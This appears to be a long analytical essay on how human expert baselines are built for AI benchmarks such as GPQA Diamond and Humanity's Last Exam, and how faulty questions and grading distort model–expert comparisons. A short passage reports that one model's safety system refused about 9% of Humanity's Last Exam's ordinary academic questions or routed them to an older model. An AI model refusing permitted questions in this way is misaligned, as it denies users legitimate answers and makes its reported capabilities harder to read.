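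The baselines described above have weaknesses in design, execution and reporting. MMLU's baseline was weak in design because no experts took the test. ChemBench's participants came from its makers' own circle, which is a weakness in execution. The origin of GPQA Diamond's 69.7% is uncertain because it was poorly reported, although the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab also attributes the figure to PhDs recruited by OpenAI.

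Differences in working conditions are especially serious because they can change who scores higher. In the invented results below, web search adds 15 points for every test-taker.

| | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 60% | 75% |
| Model | 55% | 70% |

The experts lead by 5 points when both sides can search or neither can. The model leads by 10 points if only the model can search, and the experts lead by 20 if only they can. A report that gives one score for each side without mentioning search could show any of these gaps.

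Laurent and colleagues found that web search and the ability to run code substantially improved models' results on several parts of LABBench2, especially questions about papers, patents and clinical trials. A biologist without a search engine would struggle with the same questions. The time allowed, the pay, and whether the test-taker sees examples first can also affect the score.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes giving people and AI systems the same instructions, examples, answer format and tools. *TasteVal* comes close to this by giving both the same time limit, computing budget and AI coding assistant, but the human experts could not use AI to design their experiments or interpret the results.

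Identical conditions aren't always fair, though. ChemBench's chemists and models received the same molecules in different forms, because making the chemists read SMILES strings would mostly have tested how well they could read the notation. Biologists normally use special software for long DNA sequences, so a baseline without it measures them working in a way few would choose. It is more useful to give each side the conditions it would have in real work and report them. A second run without tools can show how much the tools contributed.

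The choice of test-takers matters as much as the choice of tools. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* calls for a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, because its purpose is to compare AI with people in general. Most such adults would score close to chance on a graduate chemistry test, so labelling their score "human level" would make almost any recent model look superhuman.

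### What a better baseline would cost

Evaluators can reasonably reply to much of this criticism that specialists are scarce, busy and expensive. At GPQA's rate of about $100 an hour and half an hour per question, having one expert answer each of SuperGPQA's 26,529 questions would take more than 13,000 hours and cost about $1.3 million. *TasteVal* paid each of its 24 specialists for 4 to 16 hours of background reading, or 96 to 384 hours in total, before anyone started a task.

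A sample would be much cheaper. Five questions from each of SuperGPQA's 285 fields make 1,425 questions, which would take about 710 hours and cost about $71,000. The standard error would be at most 1.3 points by the simple formula. It would be harder to find a qualified person in every field, including light industry and military science. Evaluators could instead sample from a few fields and limit their claims to those.

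Spreading the work over many people also helps. If specialists' true abilities have a standard deviation of 15 points, the average of ten specialists has a standard error of at least 4.7 points (15/√10), however many questions each answers. With 40 specialists, the minimum is 2.4 points. For the same number of paid hours, 40 people answering 10 questions each will usually give a better estimate than 10 people answering 40 each, although recruiting 40 people takes more effort.

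A small baseline is generally better than none. *Best Practice*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, points out that human scores help people judge whether 10% on a test is a strong or a poor result. It adds that baselines should be statistically robust, and it lists human labour among the practical limits evaluators have to consider. If a human comparison is not feasible, *STREAM (ChemBio)* accepts an explanation and another reference point, such as earlier models' scores or expert judgement.

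Scarcity is a much weaker excuse for poor reporting, because evaluators already know how many people they tested and under what conditions. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three AI developers' reports from spring 2025 against the *STREAM* standard. All three included some of the recommended details, but many details appeared inconsistently and a few were missing from all three. The developers could close many of these gaps by copying one another's best practices.

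## What would experts score on Humanity's Last Exam?

HLE has no official expert baseline. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the *Nature* article about the test, describes a marked gap between language models and "the expert human frontier" but reports only model scores. The organisers add that high accuracy would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended academic questions, without specifying how high. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the article's preprint, includes detailed instructions for question reviewers but no human score either.

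The "expert human frontier" makes most sense as the combined knowledge of all the contributors. Each question's writer, at least, can supply the answer in the key, so if the nearly 1,000 contributors each answered only their own questions, two or three on average, they would together score close to 100%. No single person could come near that score.

Suppose a chemist answers 70% of HLE's chemistry questions correctly and guesses blindly on everything else. Chemistry makes up 7% of the test, so it contributes 4.9 points, and guessing adds at most 4.5. The chemist's total is about 9%, close to the 8.0% that OpenAI's o1 scored when HLE came out. (A real chemist would do somewhat better, because most know some mathematics and physics.)

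### Where the 90% figure comes from

Articles about HLE nevertheless often state that experts score about 90%. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) gives this figure for experts "in their respective domains" but cites no source. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), by the software consultancy IntuitionLabs, gives the same figure. A PDF version of the article links to the blog of Galileo, a company that sells tools for testing language models.

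The claim that experts score nearly 90% traces back to a post on that blog from 1 August 2025, *Why AI Still Score Low on Humanity's Last Exam* (Bronsdon, 2025). The post attributes the score to "the benchmark's research findings", but neither the preprint nor the *Nature* article contains such a finding. The post also contradicts itself. It puts the best models below 30% in some passages and above 80% in others, and it calls the people it says scored 90% "human grad students" in one sentence and "human experts" in another.

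None of these publications identifies a test in which experts scored 90%, so the figure appears unsupported, though an earlier source may exist. One guess is that it was confused with the usual expert estimate for MMLU, which is 89.8%. Another is that someone misread HLE's expert agreement rate of 84.6%.

In August 2026, IntuitionLabs added a warning to its article against comparing model scores with "an invented overall human score", but the article still includes the 90% figure.

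### How the organisers built the test

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for AI development, offered $500,000 in prizes. The writers of the best 50 questions received $5,000 for each, and the next 500 questions earned $500 each. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. The selection then went as follows:

1. **Test against models.** Contributors entered a question, its answer and a detailed solution. The system put the question to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and text-only questions also went to two smaller or earlier relatives of o1. An exact-match question passed only if every model failed. A multiple-choice question could pass if one model got it right, since that might have been luck. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.
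2. **First review.** Reviewers with graduate degrees scored questions in their own fields from 0 to 5 and suggested improvements. Each question received one to three reviews, and about 6,000 candidates remained.
3. **Second review.** The organisers and the most thorough of the first reviewers picked the best candidates. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) gives the result as 2,700 public questions and a private set, which the organisers keep back to find out whether models do better on the public questions merely because they have seen them.
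4. **Corrections after release.** The organisers paid members of the public to report errors. They also removed questions whose answers were easy to find on the web, and filled some of the gaps from a reserve. The final set of 2,500 public questions appeared in April 2025.

Some of the 70,000 attempts were probably revised versions of earlier questions. When a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged the writer to change the question, for instance by adding more answer options, and try again.

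None of these steps required an expert to solve a question without seeing the answer. The organisers expected a review to take three to five minutes. Reviewers had to check that the answer looked plausible, but they didn't have to verify it fully if that would take more than five minutes or they lacked the background. GPQA's expert validators, by comparison, spent roughly fifteen minutes on each question and had to choose an answer themselves.

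The reviewers' instructions also show that "expert-level" is a loose description of the questions. Most had to be at graduate level or above, but easier questions were acceptable if the models failed them, and so were a handful about films and television. The subjects include chess and classical ballet. One published example is how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail region supports. Many ornithologists would probably have to look that up, and it is hard to say whether the question falls within the field of someone who studies bird migration.

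### What the audits measured

The organisers' closest equivalent to a human test was a pair of audits before release, in which students from leading American universities fully solved a sample of questions. The organisers published only the 15.4% disagreement that remained after discussion, not the share of the students' first answers that matched the key. That share would have given HLE a rough student baseline, provided the students worked without seeing the key.

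According to the *Nature* article, each of the two audit rounds covered 200 questions, while Phan and colleagues give 300 and describe the auditors as expert reviewers. Neither sample size can produce exactly 15.4%, because 31 out of 200 is 15.5% and 46 out of 300 is 15.3%, so the organisers presumably adjusted the raw result. With samples this small, the standard error is between two and three percentage points in any case.

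The rule for counting a disagreement matters more than the sample size. In a separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions, the organisers found about 18% disagreement when several reviewers and the question writer discussed each case. Counting every question on which at least one reviewer dissented would have raised that to 25%. Expert agreement on these questions is therefore about 82% or 75%, depending on the rule, but neither figure measures how many a biologist could answer.

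### What adversarial filtering does to a comparison

The organisers call the models' low first scores "partially by design" because of adversarial filtering. University of Sydney (2026) gives the same reason for the contrast with older tests, on which chatbots scored above 90%.

This kind of selection can greatly distort a comparison. In an invented example, a model and an expert are equally able, each answering 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. An organiser then removes the 600 that the model answered correctly. The model scores 0% on the remaining 400, and the expert's score depends on how many of the removed questions the expert had also answered correctly.

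| Questions both could answer | Expert's correct answers among the 400 left | Expert's score | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 500 | 100 | 25% | 0% |
| 360 | 240 | 60% | 0% |
| 200 | 400 | 100% | 0% |

The third row is the expected result if whether the expert could answer a question were unrelated to whether the model could, since 60% of 600 is 360. Across the table, the expert's lead ranges from 0 to 100 points, although both could answer the same number of questions at the start. If the organiser had instead removed the questions the expert could answer, the model would have led by the same margins.

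Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* describes HLE as "built to be hard for AI and favorable to human experts". HLE was built to be hard for AI, but it favors experts only in the sense that its filter put AI models at a disadvantage. The organisers did not select questions for being solvable by experts. GPQA Diamond included a question only if at least one expert validator had answered it correctly, so a question that only its writer could answer could have entered HLE but not Diamond.

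The real filter was less absolute than the one in the example. Although o1 had to fail every exact-match question during collection, it scored 8.0% on the finished test. The organisers attribute such scores to randomness in the models' answers and lucky guesses, and warn that small improvements near zero are weak evidence of progress.

Models that took no part in the filtering are a useful check. If the filter had merely collected the peculiar blind spots of a few models, others should have done much better. According to Phan and colleagues, they did not:

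| Model | Part of the filter? | Score on HLE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% |
| o1 | Yes | 8.0% |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | 8.5% (text-only questions) |
| o3-mini | No | 13.4% (text-only questions) |

The questions were thus hard for language models of that period in general. They may be hard for everyone, or the models may have had the same gaps because they learned from similar text. Scores from human specialists would help to distinguish these explanations. If specialists also did badly, it would be much more likely that the questions are hard for everyone.

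Without expert scores, HLE, like SuperGPQA, measures only how far models are from a perfect score. In Texas A&M (2026), a contributor named Nguyen calls the test one of the clearest assessments of "the gap between AI and human intelligence" and adds that the gap remains wide, but no human score supports that claim. Models now score far higher than they did when the test was released, but HLE alone can't show whether or when a model overtook the specialists.

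### What a usable baseline would require

Experience with law exams shows that testing people is difficult. *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark drawn from 340 law exams, gave some of its open-ended questions to people and concluded that a direct comparison with models was inappropriate. Law students learn to write concisely under time pressure, which models do not face. The language models that marked the answers also agreed less with human experts on people's answers, because the marking instructions were written mainly for models. Students also do not take courses in every area of law. A smaller experiment with 30 multiple-choice questions on Swiss law suggested that training in the relevant field substantially improves scores, but the paper calls this result preliminary.

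HLE's short answers avoid most of the marking problem, though a person should still check any human answer that the automatic grader rejects. Specialties are a much bigger problem because HLE covers over a hundred subjects instead of one. The evaluators would have to decide in advance how narrow a "field" is and publish that decision, because testing ornithologists on bird questions could give very different results from testing biologists on all biology questions. People who wrote or reviewed a question should not answer it.

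The evaluators would also need questions whose answers are not online. Anyone can download HLE's public questions with the answer key, so an expert with web access might come across the answers. The private set would be safer, as would new questions for HLE-Rolling, a version that the organisers update regularly, if experts answered them before publication. Models would then have to answer the same questions under stated conditions, since their published scores are for the public set.

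Even with a perfect panel, evaluators could remove the effect of the filter only by including some of the questions that the organisers rejected because models had answered them correctly. In the invented example above, the model and the expert both score 60% when all 1,000 questions are included. Real submissions would still be biased against models, because contributors were competing to write questions that models would fail, but the bias would be smaller.

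Measuring expert scores on HLE would cost little compared with the benchmark itself. If two experts for each of 400 questions spent an hour apiece, at GPQA's rate of roughly $100 an hour, the total would be $80,000, or about a sixth of HLE's prize money. The standard error from the choice of questions would be at most 2.5 percentage points. If each expert needed three hours per question, the total would be $240,000, still less than half of the prize money. Finding two suitable experts for each question would be harder, but the organisers already have a list of contributors at more than 500 institutions, who could answer one another's unpublished questions.

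## How large is the gap, and which way does it run?

On GPQA Diamond, language models went from about 31 percentage points behind the experts to about 26 points ahead in less than three years. On HLE, which has no expert baseline, the best score rose from 8% to 65% in under two years. None of these scores are corrected for faulty questions or wrong answer keys.

### GPQA Diamond since 2023

The table below compares OpenAI's own models with the 69.7% expert baseline:

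| Date | Model | Score | Difference from 69.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | GPT-4 | 39% | −31 points |
| September 2024 | o1 | 77.3% | +8 points |
| December 2024 | o3 | 87.7% | +18 points |
| Late 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 92% | +22 points |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 96.0% | +26 points |

*FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives the latest one. The OpenAI page also lists other companies' models close behind, with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 95.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 93.7%.

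The date when models overtook the experts is less certain than it looks in the table. By the simple formula, o1's lead of 7.6 points has a standard error of 4.4 points, so it could be due to chance in which questions were chosen. Vals AI later measured o1 at only 73.2%, seven questions ahead of the experts, though it may have tested a different version, since OpenAI ran its own test before releasing the model. The lead of o3, three months after o1's, was more than four times its standard error.

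Out of 198 questions, the experts missed 60 and GPT-6 Astra missed about 8. A perfect score would widen the model's lead by only four points. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond from its main index in September because the test was saturated.

### Checking the developers' own scores

Four of the five scores above come from OpenAI, which has an interest in high numbers. To test whether developers exaggerate, Epoch AI independently ran GPQA Diamond on one leading model from each of eight companies. The table below omits one of the eight, Mistral Large, because its developer had not published a GPQA score.

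| Model | Developer's score | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |

Epoch AI divided each difference by the standard error of its own score. For GPT-5, that is 1.2 / 2.2, or 0.55. A result beyond 1.96 would have counted as a significant discrepancy, and no model's result went beyond 1.0. Epoch AI concluded that systematic exaggeration is rare.

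The check could have caught only large exaggerations. With standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, a developer could have inflated a score by about four points, and in some cases six, without crossing the threshold. The threshold was also more lenient than it needed to be, because the standard errors allow for luck in the choice of questions even though both sides used the same 198.

Six of the seven developers' scores were higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference was 1.1 points. Seven coin tosses produce a split at least that lopsided about one time in eight, so this could be chance or a slight upward bias. Either way, the difference is tiny compared with a 26-point lead. More recent scores show no such bias. Artificial Analysis measured GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%, slightly above OpenAI's own figure.

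### HLE with and without tools

In the HLE scores below, "tools" usually means web search and the ability to run code.

| Date | Model | Score | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | o1 | 8.0% | No |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 25.3% | No |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 48.4% | No |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 64.7% | Yes |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 55.5% | Probably not |
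| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 57.2% | Yes |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.0% | Yes |

The August figure is from Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard*, which uses the 2,158 questions without images and accepts one answer to each. Its description mentions no tools. In OpenAI's table, the same model scores 63.8% with tools. Claude Opus 5 scores 54.9% on the leaderboard and 63.6% with tools. Tools therefore seem to add eight or nine points to each model's score, although the two sets of questions are not identical. Some of that gain could come from finding the published answers online.

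The best score with tools has barely changed since April, when Anthropic reported 64.7% for Mythos Preview, according to AI Stats, a site that collects benchmark results. The questions models still get wrong may mostly be too hard for them, or may mostly have wrong answers in the key.

Claude Fable 5's scores also partly reflect another model's answers, because Anthropic's safety system can pass flagged questions to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded this in about 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly science questions from tests such as GPQA and HLE. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 refused 9% of HLE's questions and scored 53%. Opus 4.8 answers just under half of HLE correctly, so it probably contributed about four of those percentage points. If refusals counted as wrong answers, Fable 5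 would have scored about 49%.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced HLE in its index with HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 questions refined by HLE's organisers. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest with 68%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 64% and Claude Fable 5.1 with 60%. The 68% does not show progress over the 65.0% on the original test, because the questions differ.

Even the order of the models changed, with Fable 5.1 eight points ahead of GPT-6 Astra on HLE with tools but four points behind on HLE-Diamond. A month later, the newest flagship models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, took first and second place on HLE-Diamond, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

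### Open-weight models

DeepSeek's open-weight model R1, released in January 2025, scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, 1.8 points above the experts' 69.7%. The standard error of that difference is about 4.6 points, so the gap is too small to show whether R1 or the experts did better.

By September 2026, the best Chinese models were far above the experts and close to the best closed models. Vals AI measured these scores:

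| Model | Developer | GPQA Diamond | Behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Google | 95.5% | |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | Alibaba | 93.7% | 1.8 points |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 92.9% | 2.5 points |
| MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax | 92.7% | 2.8 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 92.4% | 3.0 points |
| GLM 5.3 | Z.ai | 88.1% | 7.3 points |

Not all Chinese models are open-weight. Alibaba, for example, has usually kept its Max models closed, while DeepSeek has usually published its weights. Open-weight models therefore probably lagged by about three points, or six questions, on this test.

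One way to measure the lag in months is to find when a closed model first reached the same score. The DeepSeek V4 Pro version in the table dates from 13 August 2026. On the same leaderboard, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 91.7% in November 2025, less than two questions below DeepSeek's score, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview passed that score in February 2026. The lag is therefore six to nine months, compared with about four for R1, but at scores this high, one or two questions can shift the estimate by several months.

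The lag is much larger on harder tests. On HLE-Diamond, Artificial Analysis measured 37% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model it classed as open-weight, and 68% for Claude Opus 5.5. On Terminal-Bench-Science, where models carry out research tasks on a computer, Kimi scored 34% and the top model scored 63%. Moonshot had not released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights at the time, and the best model that people could download scored 13% on the research tasks.

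When Artificial Analysis introduced a new version of its index, the overall gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. The gap grew because the new version replaced several tests on which it had been smaller, not because open-weight models had become worse. Judged by GPQA Diamond alone, open-weight models appear to have almost caught up.

### Putting people and models on the same scale

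GPQA and HLE each give one comparison on one kind of question. In September 2026, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab published an index that combines results from many benchmarks and treats groups of people as test-takers alongside the models.

It builds on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which reduces each model's benchmark results to a single number. A single number works badly for comparing models with people. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles and close to chance on GPQA, while many models do the opposite, so no single ranking fits both. The lab therefore gave every test-taker four abilities. The expected score on a benchmark is

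g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^−(S − d))

where *g* is the score from blind guessing, *d* is the benchmark's difficulty and *S* is the test-taker's weighted skill. To get *S*, the method multiplies each of the four abilities by the benchmark's weight for it and adds up the results. If a four-option test has a difficulty equal to the test-taker's weighted skill, the expected score is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5, or 62.5%. With a weighted skill two units higher, it is about 91%. Because the abilities are added together, strength in one can make up for weakness in another.

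The researchers did not decide in advance what the four abilities were. They named each one after the benchmarks that depended on it most:

- **Scientific knowledge and reasoning:** GPQA's subjects, FrontierMath, and the biology and chemistry parts of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons.
- **Fluid intelligence:** abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI, in which the test-taker works out a rule from a few examples.
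- **Agentic capabilities:** long tasks carried out on a computer.
- **Legacy QA:** older question-answering tests that few recent models have taken.

The people fall into nine tiers, including average humans, skilled generalists, domain experts and committees of domain experts.

The main weakness is the lack of data. Only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores. Many different combinations of abilities and weights fit so few scores equally well, and the first attempts produced conflicting answers, so the researchers had to add two assumptions. They assumed that a newer model in a family is probably better than the one before it, although the data can override this. They also fixed an ordering of people, in which a domain expert is at least as good as a skilled generalist on every ability, and a committee is at least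 as good as its members.

With both assumptions, ten runs of the method agreed on the four abilities. Four of the ten still placed the human tiers differently, mainly on agentic capabilities, but the tiers' positions on the science axis hardly changed.

On that axis, the best models were above every human tier, with probabilities of 0.85 to 0.95. The underlying scores all point the same way:

| Test | Domain experts | Best model | Model's lead |
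|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP Chemistry | 43.3% | 80.9% | 37.6 points |
| WMDP Biology | 60.5% | 87.5% | 27.0 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 81.2% | 94.6% | 13.4 points |

The GPQA comparison uses the original validators' score, which is inflated by selection. If it used 69.7% instead, the lead would be 24.9 points. The table supports a stronger conclusion about individual experts than about committees, because no committee took GPQA or WMDP. The index's estimate of how well a committee would do is based on the assumed ordering and on other tests.

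A position on the axis is not the same as a test score. The index places every model since 2023 above the human tiers in science, even though GPT-4 scored about 31 points below the experts on GPQA Diamond that year. The method can reconcile the two by crediting part of the experts' GPQA score to their other abilities, such as solving puzzles. The researchers think the science axis mostly rewards broad recall.

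On abstract puzzles, the index puts experts ahead of the best models, which were at about the level of skilled generalists. This ranking depends heavily on the researchers' assumption that experts are at least as good at puzzles as skilled generalists. The human scores for ARC-AGI, its successor ARC-AGI-2 and the other main puzzle test come from average people and science graduates, not domain experts.

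The experts may also no longer lead. The index covers models up to August 2026 and projects that models will match the domain experts on puzzles by spring 2027. OpenAI then reported 95.0% for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-2, where the average human test-taker scores 60% and a panel of people solves nearly every task. GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a player learns an unfamiliar environment. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, described the result as effectively human parity.

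### How the expert figure changes the answer

When a model scores close to the experts' level, which of them is ahead depends on the baseline used. The next table compares three models with each of the four GPQA figures, although only 69.7% and 81.2% are scores on Diamond.

| Model | Score | Against 65% | Against 69.7% | Against 74% | Against 81.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | +4.8 | +0.1 | −4.2 | −11.4 |
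| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | +6.5 | +1.8 | −2.5 | −9.7 |
| o1 | 77.3% | +12.3 | +7.6 | +3.3 | −3.9 |

Whether Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta, scored above or below the experts also depends on who ran the test. Meta measured 69.8%, slightly above the experts' 69.7%, while Vals AI measured 69.4% and Epoch AI 67.0%. It is reasonable to conclude that Maverick and the experts performed about equally well.

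The same problem arises on MMMU, the test with images. OpenAI called o1 the first model to be "competitive with human experts" on MMMU because it scored 78.2%. That is two points above the "worst" expert score of 76.2%, but four points below the "medium" score and ten below the "best".

Today's best models score higher than all four human figures on GPQA. On HLE, it is unclear whether models or experts would score higher. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 65.0%, which is about 20 points below the expert agreement rate of 84.6% (not a test score) and more than 50 points above the roughly 9% estimated for a lone chemist. A team with one specialist for each subject would score somewhere between the chemist and the question writers, so it could score above or below the model.

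## How much of the gap comes from faulty questions and marking?

If a share *e* of the answer keys is wrong, even a flawless solver scores only about 1 − *e*. For HLE, the organisers' estimate of expert disagreement would put this ceiling at about 85%.

A real test-taker solves only a share *a* of the sound questions, and also matches a share *m* of the wrong keys by luck or by making the same mistake as the writer:

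score = (1 − *e*) × *a* + *e* × *m*

If two test-takers match the wrong keys equally often, the last term cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, so the measured gap is 1 − *e* times the real one. Suppose 20% of the keys are wrong and nobody matches them. A model that solves 90% of the other questions scores 72%, and an expert who solves 70% of them scores 56%, so the measured gap is 16 points instead of 20.

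Wrong answer keys therefore shrink a lead, whether experts or models are ahead. They can reverse the lead only if one side's answers match more of the wrong keys than the other's. The problem is worse on tests that no expert has taken, such as HLE, because people compare a model's score with 100%, so every faulty question adds to the apparent gap.

### The Yale-led audit of six physics benchmarks

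Physicists who use frontier models in their work often find them very capable, yet the same models score poorly on physics benchmarks. To find out why, Ansari and colleagues, most of them at Yale, tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol on questions without images from six benchmarks. UGPhysics, PHYBench and PRISM-Physics draw on existing exercises and exams. Specialists wrote original questions for the other three: HLE-Physics, CMT-Benchmark (50 questions on the theory of solids and other condensed matter) and CritPt (70 research-style challenges).

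Faculty members and graduate researchers then reviewed questions in their own areas and labelled each problem case as a benchmark error, a grader error or a model error. If the question or answer key was faulty, the case counted as a benchmark error whatever the model answered.

| Benchmark | Cases | Model errors | Grader errors | Benchmark errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 8 | 4 | 86 |
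| CMT-Benchmark | 32 | 2 | unknown | 30 |
| CritPt | 26 | 5 | unknown | 21 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 3 | 40 | 13 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 0 | 48 | 26 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 1 | 3 | 18 |
| All six | 308 | 19 | 95 | 194 |

Only 19 of the 308 cases, or 6%, were the model's fault. Benchmark errors made up 63% and grader errors 31%.

Most of the grader errors came from programs that compare answers by rule, such as the PHYBench grader that rejected an expression for the rope tension equivalent to the one in the answer key. The PRISM-Physics grader rejected an answer to a four-part diving problem even though every part matched the key.

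Readers can spot some benchmark errors without knowing any physics. One HLE question asks for (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), where the two angles are between stars in the sky. A cosine is never greater than 1, so the result cannot be negative, yet the answer key had −√2. The question writer used the right formula but made a mistake in the final arithmetic, and the correct answer is 2 − √2.

Other faults take a specialist to notice. One CritPt challenge is to find the lowest energy of the Kitaev honeycomb model, a theoretical magnet, with all coupling strengths set to 1. Physicists describe the spins in such a magnet with either Pauli matrices or spin operators, which are half as large. Each term in the energy is a product of two of them, so the two conventions give energies differing by a factor of four. The question did not specify a convention, so the reviewer added the energy formula and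 left the rest unchanged.

GPT-5.6-Sol's scores rose on all six benchmarks after the corrections:

| Benchmark | Questions before | Questions after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 70 | 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% |
| PHYBench | 100 | 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
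| UGPhysics | 100 | 82 | 83.0% | 92.1% |

All of these scores are averages over four attempts (mean@4), except the first CritPt score, which Artificial Analysis measured as an average over five. No group of physicists took the corrected tests, so the new scores show how close the model is to a perfect score, not whether it beats an expert.

### How solid are the corrected scores?

**HLE-Physics.** This is the least convincing of the three expert-written benchmarks. To save reviewers' time, the team audited only the 98 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt in a separate run. Reviewers found 86 of them faulty, and the team dropped those. If the model had scored zero on all 86, dropping them would by itself have raised its score to

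47.3% × 202 / 116 ≈ 82%

without one additional correct answer. The actual corrected score was 78.7%. In numbers of questions, the model went from an average of about 95 correct out of 202 to 91 out of 116, so the whole rise comes from the shorter test.

Shortening the test is legitimate if the 86 questions were faulty, but the procedure could have favoured the model in two ways. First, nobody checked the answer keys for the 104 questions that the model was marked as getting right. If 16 of those keys were also wrong, dropping those questions too would lower its score to about 75%.

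Second, reviewers may have blamed a question when the model was at fault. Two people reviewed 84 of the 98 questions and disagreed about 24. In 13 of those, one reviewer blamed the benchmark and the other blamed the model. A third reviewer then decided. If all 13 were model errors and the team wrongly dropped them all, putting them back would give a score of about 71%. Reviewers could also have made the same mistake as each other, especially since they saw the model's response and an AI-written preliminary review before deciding.

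Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that the two HLE-Physics scores cover different questions. They reply that in many cases the model had solved the dropped question correctly and the key was wrong, so the dropped questions are not simply ones it cannot do. This is a good answer for cases like −√2, but it doesn't apply to questions with no definite answer or address the 104 unchecked keys. Still, even in the pessimistic calculations above, the model scores more than 20 points higher than it originally did.

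The evidence from CMT-Benchmark is much stronger. Specialists reviewed all 50 questions regardless of how the model had answered, repaired 29 and dropped one. Dropping that question could have raised the score from 61.0% to at most 62.2%, and the team used the same grader before and after, so nearly all of the 26-point rise comes from the repairs.

Repairing a question could make it easier, since the repair often states assumptions that the solver would otherwise have to choose. Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that choosing suitable assumptions is part of physics, but say they added only what was needed for a unique answer and did not simplify the intended task.

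One repaired question, about a simple model of a magnet, asks which of four statements are true. The original answer key was (a) and (c), but GPT-5.6-Sol answered (a) and (b). The reviewer found that the answer depended on unstated details, including whether the magnet was a one-dimensional chain. After these details were added, the correct answer was (a), (b) and (c), which the model then gave. The new wording may have helped the model, but a physicist who made different, equally reasonable assumptions would also have been marked wrong on the original question.

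About 50 points of the 55-point rise on CritPt had nothing to do with badly worded questions. GPT-5.6-Sol already scored 82.6% on the 56 challenges that the team had the expertise to audit, before any were repaired. Repairing 19 challenges and dropping two raised its score to 87.5%.

The choice of challenges cannot explain that 50-point rise either. If the model had failed all 14 challenges that the team left out, it would still have scored 66% on the full set. Most of the rise must come from different reference answers and marking, though differences in how the two evaluators ran the model may also have contributed.

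CritPt's official answers are not public, so the reviewers worked out their own, one reviewer per challenge. The reviewers could use AI tools but had to verify the results themselves. If a reviewer and the model made the same mistake, the model's answer was marked correct. Nobody can rule this out without comparing the reviewers' answers with the official ones.

Ansari and colleagues think the original marking is the more likely source of error, because they found many grader errors on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics. They also cite a separate audit by Anthropic, which had experts correct 31 CritPt problem statements and then measured 88.4% for Claude Fable 5.1. The two teams used different models, graders and corrected questions, so it is partly a coincidence that 87.5% and 88.4% are so close. But it would be surprising if both teams had independently inflated a score near 30% to almost 90%.

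### Other audits of HLE

In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, reported that many of HLE's chemistry and biology answers conflict with published research. Using human review and AI analysis, FutureHouse found about 29% of the answers incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of vetted questions.

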